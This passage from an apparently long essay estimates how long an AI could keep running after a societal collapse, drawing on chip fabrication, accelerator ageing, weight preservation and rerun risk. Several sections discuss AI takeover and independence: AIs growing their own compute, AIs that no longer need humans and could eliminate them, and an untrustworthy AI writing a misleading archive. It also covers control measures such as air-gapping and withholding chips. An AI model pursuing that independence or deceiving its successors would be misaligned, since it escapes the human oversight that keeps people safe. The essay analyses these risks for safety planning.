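Memory takes up much more space. The weights fill 500 gigabytes, and a large memory chip of that generation held 64 megabytes, so the model needs about 7,800 chips. Each bit took up about 0.25 square micrometres, including the circuits around it, so the 4 trillion bits need about 1 square metre of silicon, or 32 perfect wafers of the size Zeloof bought. If each chip draws 0.1 watts when idle, the memory uses 780 watts. Generating five tokens a second adds about 100 watts, because each token requires reading 16 gigabytes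 at about 150 picojoules a bit.

The whole machine might therefore run on one to three kilowatts, including processors, connections and power supply losses. That is comparable to the four Mac Studios described earlier, and a modest solar installation could supply it. The estimate is rough, and nobody has built such a machine. It suggests that a computer made with old technology would be bulky and hard to assemble, but not necessarily impossible to power.

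The workshop chips are a different matter. The area for a given number of bits grows with the square of the feature size:

| Smallest feature | Silicon for a trillion parameters (500 GB) | Silicon for 8 billion parameters (4 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nanometres | 1 square metre | 80 square cm |
| 1 micrometre | 59 square metres | 0.5 square metres |
| 5 micrometres | 1,500 square metres | 12 square metres |
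| 10 micrometres | 5,900 square metres | 47 square metres |

At 5 micrometres, even the small model would need 120,000 one-square-centimetre chips, the largest size the Hacker Fab's machine can hold. At 130 nanometres, it would need about 63 memory chips, which would fit on a few circuit boards. A model distilled from the large one before the old hardware failed would therefore be a much more realistic first goal.

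With 30 layers and the assumptions above, one electron beam would take 28 years to write the memory for the large model at 10 nanoamperes, or just under three years at 100. Printing from masks would be faster. Spare rows would let many imperfect memory chips work.

Survivors could simplify the chips further by building the weights into read-only memory. Because the weights never change, the chips wouldn't need the tiny capacitors that hold data in ordinary memory and have to be constantly refreshed. An electron beam could draw a different pattern on every chip as easily as the same one. However, a mistake in the weights would be permanent, and a new model would need new chips.

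The chip industry took about 30 years to get from 10-micrometre to 130-nanometre processes, with growing budgets and staff. Survivors with an AI could skip the dead ends because they would know which methods worked. They would still have to control dust, make pure chemicals and keep old machines running. Repeating this progress in a few decades seems possible for a community of many thousands with a surviving fab, but there is no precedent to base an estimate on.

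### Growing a computer instead

Some people think a superintelligent AI could avoid fabs altogether. Byrnes argues that because brains exist, it must be possible to grow brain-like computing devices from plants and oxygen, in vats tended by robots. Yudkowsky prefers algae, which are already tiny solar-powered factories that copy themselves. He thinks a superintelligence could redesign them to build enough computing hardware for it to run on. Cotra takes seriously the idea of tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves, developed through laboratory research that AI systems direct from a data centre. She finds it hard to be confident that the chance of this is very low.

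Biology shows that cheap materials can grow into a powerful computer that uses about 20 watts, but not that anyone can design one. Lee compares the problem to flight. Engineers build aircraft that outperform birds in some ways, but they are nowhere near building a machine with a bird's energy efficiency that can land on a branch.

Experiments in computing with living cells have not got far. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that about 800,000 living nerve cells in a dish had learned to play the video game Pong somewhat better than chance. The cells needed a steady supply of nutrients and an ordinary chip to pass signals in and out. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, over 100,000 times as many. Engineered microbes can carry out only a handful of simple logic operations, which often take hours.

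Even if a vat of nerve cells worked as a computer, the old AI couldn't copy its weights into it, because nobody knows how to set billions of living connections to chosen values. The AI would probably have to teach it instead, which would produce a new mind whose aims somebody would have to check. The research would also need laboratories and fresh chemicals, and it would have to succeed before the old chips failed.

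## How long the whole chain could hold

To run indefinitely, an AI needs a supply of new chips before its last usable old ones fail. If T_new is the time until the first replacement computer works, and T_old is the time until the old stock runs out, the condition is

T_new < T_old

An old accelerator is usable only if the group can still load the AI's weights onto it, power it and repair it. A long power cut doesn't rule out later use, provided that the machines can restart and somebody still has a readable copy of the weights.

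After the first replacement, production has to keep pace with wear. The computer sketched above for a trillion-parameter model, built with 130-nanometre technology, needs about 7,800 memory chips. If each chip lasts 20 years, a fab has to make about 390 working replacements a year. A model with 8 billion parameters needs only 63 chips and about three replacements a year. The fab must also replace its own worn-out tools, which may be harder than making the chips.

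Survivors would probably become independent of old stock one type of part at a time. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes a similar process for machine-run industry in space, where early sites would import precision parts, special tools and spares, and later ones would make more of these themselves. A village might learn to make lead-acid batteries in its first decade and capacitors in its second, and still depend on scavenged chips in its fifth. Each new skill would lengthen T_old, because fewer servers would stop for lack of a simple part. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) lists data centres that run for centuries on local energy among the requirements for self-maintaining industry in space, and puts humanity today well short of that threshold.

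How long the chain could hold also depends on whether the AI still needs people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which repeated shocks destroy AI systems, and humans or other AIs restore them. If only humans can restore them, the AIs can't wipe people out without endangering themselves. If the AIs can restore themselves fast enough, their numbers can grow without limit even as the human population declines. In practice, the division between these cases is less sharp, because an AI whose robots can swap a power supply may still be unable to make a chip.

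### The weakest link at each stage

| Time since the collapse | Link most likely to break | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| First month | Electricity, as the grid fails and diesel runs out | Switching nearly everything off and moving one server to solar or hydropower |
| Rest of the first decade | Repair, because people are hungry or robot hands wear out | Enough food to free about five helpers, or a store of spare hands |
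| 10 to 50 years | Old accelerators and the electronics around them | Cool, gentle running, sealed stores and fresh start-up software |
| 50 to 200 years | The supply of new chips | A simple fab that works before the stored machines fail |
| After 200 years | The fab's tools and staff | Industry that can replace the tools, and schools that train the staff |

The weights aren't the part most likely to fail in any of these periods if somebody keeps recopying them, which takes only hours. If nobody does, the copies on flash drives could fade within the first decade, and the AI would be lost even if the accelerators still worked.

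The whole chain can be unreliable even if each link is fairly reliable. Suppose that the weights, machines, power and repairs each have an independent 90% chance of holding through any decade. The chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, for one decade and about 28% for three. This is too pessimistic for any one site, since a failure of power or repairs may only stop the AI for a while. Spreading the effort across several sites should still help. If ten such sites failed independently of one another, the chance that at least one lasted three decades without a break would be about 96%.

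How long survivors have to make new chips depends mostly on how stored machines age. The wear-out curve used earlier for running accelerators can serve for stored ones too, with S as the age by which 63% of them have failed. The table gives the number of years until only eight accelerators, enough for one server, still work:

| Accelerators in store | S = 20 years | S = 40 years | S = 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
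| 100 | 25 | 50 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 59 | 119 |
| 100,000 | 35 | 70 | 140 |
| 1 million | 37 | 74 | 148 |

Doubling S doubles the time, while storing ten thousand times as many accelerators adds less than 50%. The calculation leaves out the roughly one accelerator a year that a running server uses up, which matters only for the smallest store. S is the most important number in the table and the least certain, because nobody has measured it for modern accelerators.

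### Three kinds of collapse

The next table gives rough judgements of how long an AI could run if nobody made new chips again. The figures with helpers are based on S being between 20 and 40 years, and on a store of at least 1,000 accelerators after a pandemic but only 100 after a nuclear war or a slow decline. In the slow decline, the machines are already 15 years old when the last factory closes.

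| Collapse | With human helpers | No helpers, ordinary site | No helpers, site built for robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 30 to 75 years | Days | Months, perhaps some years |
| Nuclear war | 25 to 50 years | Hours or days | Months, if the site is undamaged |
| Slow decline | 10 to 35 years after the last factory closes | Days after the staff leave | Possibly indefinite, if robots already run the industry |

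The pandemic figures are the highest because survivors could choose among many nearly new machines.

After a nuclear war, the first decade would be the hardest time to spare workers for a server. Rodriguez expects survivors in places where the climate had changed to need unusual ways of growing food for a decade at most. A group could therefore copy the weights in the first year, seal the servers in a dry room and restart them when the harvests recovered. On the curve above, between 0.4% and 6% of the accelerators would fail during ten years in storage. But the survivors would lose the AI's advice when they most needed it, so it would be worth running a small model on a desktop computer if they could find a few solar panels.

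A slow decline could have the widest range of outcomes. A shrinking workforce would give companies a strong reason to build robots, and a century of decline would give them time. An AI that had goals of its own and enough of these robots might keep power stations fuelled and repaired even after the last person died. If companies didn't build the robots, the survivors would inherit the worst machines of the three cases. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) predicts that once a population has dwindled to nothing, machines "will simply no longer be needed and will cease to operate", but this doesn't follow, because a power station that is kept fuelled and repaired can run whether or not people need it.

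Helpers make the most difference in the early decades, and chip production makes the most difference after that. In a pandemic with helpers, 1,000 stored accelerators and S at 40 years, the old stock lasts 59 years. With the other inputs unchanged, a hundred times as many accelerators would add 11 years, and better storage that doubled S would add 60. Losing the helpers would cut the 59 years to days, or to months at a site built for robots. A working chip line by year 50 would remove the limit for as long as people could maintain it.

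### Estimates from the debate

Most published estimates are guesses in online discussions. One reader of the AI Impacts post on self-defeating AI wrote that a power-seeking AI would obviously need people for more than zero days, and that the interesting question was for how long. Other commenters' guesses range from a few years to a few thousand years.

Davidson's claim that AI could run on existing hardware for a couple of decades looks safe if people help from the start. Even a store of 100 accelerators with S at 20 years lasts 25 years. His next step, in which survivors find the easiest way to keep some computers going indefinitely, depends on making new chips before the old ones run out. If restarting today's fabs took decades, as Lee thinks possible, a group with a 59-year deadline might just manage it, but one with a 30-year deadline probably wouldn't. A simpler way of making chips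 would improve the odds, as would an AI that could teach it to the survivors.

Byrnes's opponent gave a much longer estimate for AIs that took over before automating the economy. They would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots, because they would have little computing power and the easily reached resources would be gone. The opponent didn't calculate this range. If it is right, none of the stores in the table would last long enough, and an AI could survive the wait only as stored weights. But the estimate assumes AIs without willing human labour, so it is of little use for judging a community that wants to keep its AI. The opponent also conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild supply chains, but didn't give a new estimate after that.

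Another commenter, on LessWrong, imagined being uploaded into any computer in the world after everyone else had died, with control of any 10,000 robots. The commenter thought it would be "nontrivial" to survive for more than a few years and eventually build new GPUs, but didn't call it impossible, and was considering a human-level mind rather than a superintelligent one. The number of robots doesn't seem to be the problem. Under the earlier assumptions, a robot lasts about five and a half years before a fault that the others can't repair. If such faults strike at random, 10,000 robots would take about 47 years to dwindle to two. A more serious worry is that today's robots can't do much of the work, and more robots would be little help with a task, such as soldering, that none of them can do.

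Someone replying to this comment pointed out that the mind would have a planet full of hardware. They put the half-life of semiconductors at several decades, especially when unused, and guessed that billions of processors would still work after a century, perhaps with mild repairs. With a half-life of 30 years, 10% would work after a century if failures were purely random, but none would if they followed the steep wear-out curve used above. The real share is probably somewhere between, because processors sit in very different buildings and climates, and a few dry, cool rooms could preserve some for much longer than average. But it would be unwise to count on finding a working accelerator after 100 years.

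The date of the collapse could matter more than any of this. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls self-sufficient AI plausible within five to ten years. Once AI is self-sufficient, T_new would be close to zero because the AIs would already be making their own chips, and a pandemic might hardly interrupt them. If Lee's much later dates are right, a collapse in the next few decades would still leave the AI dependent on old stock.

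### Revival after every machine has failed

An AI can also survive as weights alone. Even if every computer failed, a disc or glass plate could preserve the weights until a recovering society, centuries later, built a machine that could run the model. Which storage media would work depends on how long the recovery takes.

*How long until recovery after collapse* (Jehn, 2024) adds up the lengths of three historical stages. Going from hunting and gathering to established farming takes about 2,000 years, or perhaps 500 if the setback isn't complete. Farming societies then take about 2,500 years to reach pre-industrial complexity, based on 23 historical regions. The last stage, from there to a modern economy, takes about 500 years, based on the fall in the share of workers in farming. The total is around 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Jehn assumes good conditions, such as a stable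 climate, and is unsure that a second industrial revolution would happen, since people have used up the easiest coal and metal ores.

Rodriguez reached wider ranges in a rough draft from 2019 and 2020, which also starts from hunter-gatherers. She expects farming to return within years if the climate allows it. Her best guess for the time from farming to industry, if history ran again, is 10,000 years, with a 90% range of 500 to 30,000. If Britain's industrial revolution was a lucky accident, her best guess rises to 90,000 years. She guesses that leftover tools, books and institutions would make recovery 3 to 90 times faster, which cuts the 10,000 years to between 100 and 3,700, and the 90,000 years to between 1,000 and 33,000.

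These ranges understate her uncertainty, because she divides only the central figures by the speed-up. Dividing the whole 90% range of the better case gives about 6 to 10,000 years. The speed-up is also uncertain. Surviving institutions and values, such as the scientific method, contribute a factor of 5 to 10, more than knowledge or population, but she calls this factor very speculative. She now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did in the draft, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming harder for a very long time.

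Some researchers assume much faster recoveries. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years. In the eight where collapse could happen, they set the pause before growth resumed at 20 to 100 years. They chose these values to fit each story, so the simulation isn't evidence of how long a recovery takes.

| How far society falls | Estimated recovery | Media that might still hold the weights |
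|---|---|---|
| Industry stops but many skills survive | 20 to 100 years before growth resumes (assumed) | Film, glass, perhaps archival discs |
| Pre-industrial farming | About 500 years | Film in a cold vault, glass |
| Hunting and gathering | Anywhere from 100 to 33,000 years | Glass, or film if recovery is fast |

Better information could shorten these times. Jehn notes that China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in only 50 years by using technology that other countries had already developed. He expects survivors of a worldwide collapse to lack that advantage. A good archive would give them part of that advantage, and an AI that ran for only the first 50 years could write one suited to their conditions.

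A new society could also revive the old AI before it could train one of its own. On the estimate above, chip technology from around 2001 would be enough to run a trillion-parameter model, but training one took another two decades of progress in chips. If the new society followed roughly the same path, it would have about 20 years in which it could run the old AI but couldn't yet train a new one to match it. To do so, it would have to know that the archive existed and be able to read it.

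### Would successors work hard enough?

Putz, a visiting scholar at Forethought, expects a later society to try very hard to recover data from the lost one. Historians would be fascinated by a civilisation more advanced than their own. Investors and scientists would have even stronger reasons, because they could learn from old records which technologies were going to succeed. People who correctly guessed a decade ago that AI would matter have become rich. A society on the verge of advanced AI would also have good instruments for recovering data from old hard disks.

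MacAskill raises doubts about this, citing decaying media and lost tacit knowledge. Hard work can overcome only some of the decay. A laboratory with a suitable microscope might read a hard disk that no longer spins, but no instrument can recover a bit whose charge has leaked out of a flash cell. Putz's argument therefore applies best to backups on disk or tape, and to deliberate archives.

The successors also have to understand what they find. Blanco and colleagues point out that people may not know an archive exists, or may need years to work out what it means. They also distinguish knowing facts about a bicycle from knowing how to ride one. Most research on sending messages to the distant future has been about warning people away from nuclear and toxic waste. Messages left with an archive of weights are harder to write, because people have to learn from them how to build and operate a computer.

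Printed books could help with the first steps. Rodriguez counts about 80,000 libraries in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war, and thinks books there could last for centuries. It would cost very little, compared with training a model, to print many copies of a short account of where the weights are and how to read them, and send the copies to such libraries.

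Blanco and colleagues found that the share of technology surviving a collapse had a negligible effect on their results. Their equations made this almost inevitable, because the level of technology never affects resources or the chance of another collapse, so the finding is weak evidence against saving anything. The share of resources that a society recovered had a large effect, and they interpret that share as including preserved knowledge.

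### The risk of a second run

The effect on rerun risk depends on what survives and whether people should trust it. The table below keeps the 17% first-run risk and 10% chance of a setback from MacAskill's example. The 30% and 50% figures are assumptions.

| Outcome after a setback | Added existential risk |
|---|---|
| No AI survives | 1.4 points |
| A trustworthy AI runs until society recovers | Close to 0 |
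| A trustworthy AI's weights survive, with a 30% chance of revival in time | 1.0 point |
| A trustworthy AI runs for 50 years and is then lost | Up to 1.4 points, less if it taught people well |
| An untrustworthy AI survives, with a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe | 4.2 points |

An AI that ran for only 50 years could still reduce the danger by recording how its developers had aligned it and helping survivors copy that record onto film. Putz adds that successors would learn early on that a previous civilisation had built something like human-level AI, which would change how governments handled AI even if every technical detail was lost. MacAskill is less hopeful that people learn from disasters, since he doesn't think the Spanish flu left the world better prepared for Covid-19. A commenter disagreed, arguing that earlier pandemics had helped researchers develop vaccines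 quickly. Records could also lead survivors to redevelop AI faster. As Putz says, investors who knew that AI would pay off might fund it much sooner, and this could leave less time to make it safe.

Preserving an AI can increase the risk if people aren't sure they can trust it. Let a be the chance that the surviving AI is trustworthy, m the chance that an untrustworthy one causes an existential catastrophe, and p₂ the risk of a second run without any surviving AI. If a trustworthy AI removes the rerun risk completely, preserving the AI lowers the total risk only when

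(1 − a) × m < p₂

The safer a second run would be, the more confident people need to be in the old AI before they keep it. With m at 50%, a has to be above 66% if p₂ is 17%, and above 80% if p₂ is 10%, Ord's figure for AI alone.

That confidence would depend on the cause of the collapse. After a pandemic, survivors might have years of good experience with the AI. After a failed AI takeover, the weights they were most likely to find could belong to one of the systems that had attacked them. Successors who found a plate of weights 500 years later would know the AI only from its own archive, which an untrustworthy AI might have written. They would also need to ask whom it was trained to obey, because an AI that faithfully serves a vanished government could be dangerous without being misaligned.

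Groups running such an AI could start it on a computer with no connection to a network or robots, and check its advice on matters they understood before relying on it for others. A community could also keep control of chip production by running its own small fab. It could then supply the chips the AI needed to keep running indefinitely, or withhold them to stop it. If the community died out, the AI would eventually stop too.
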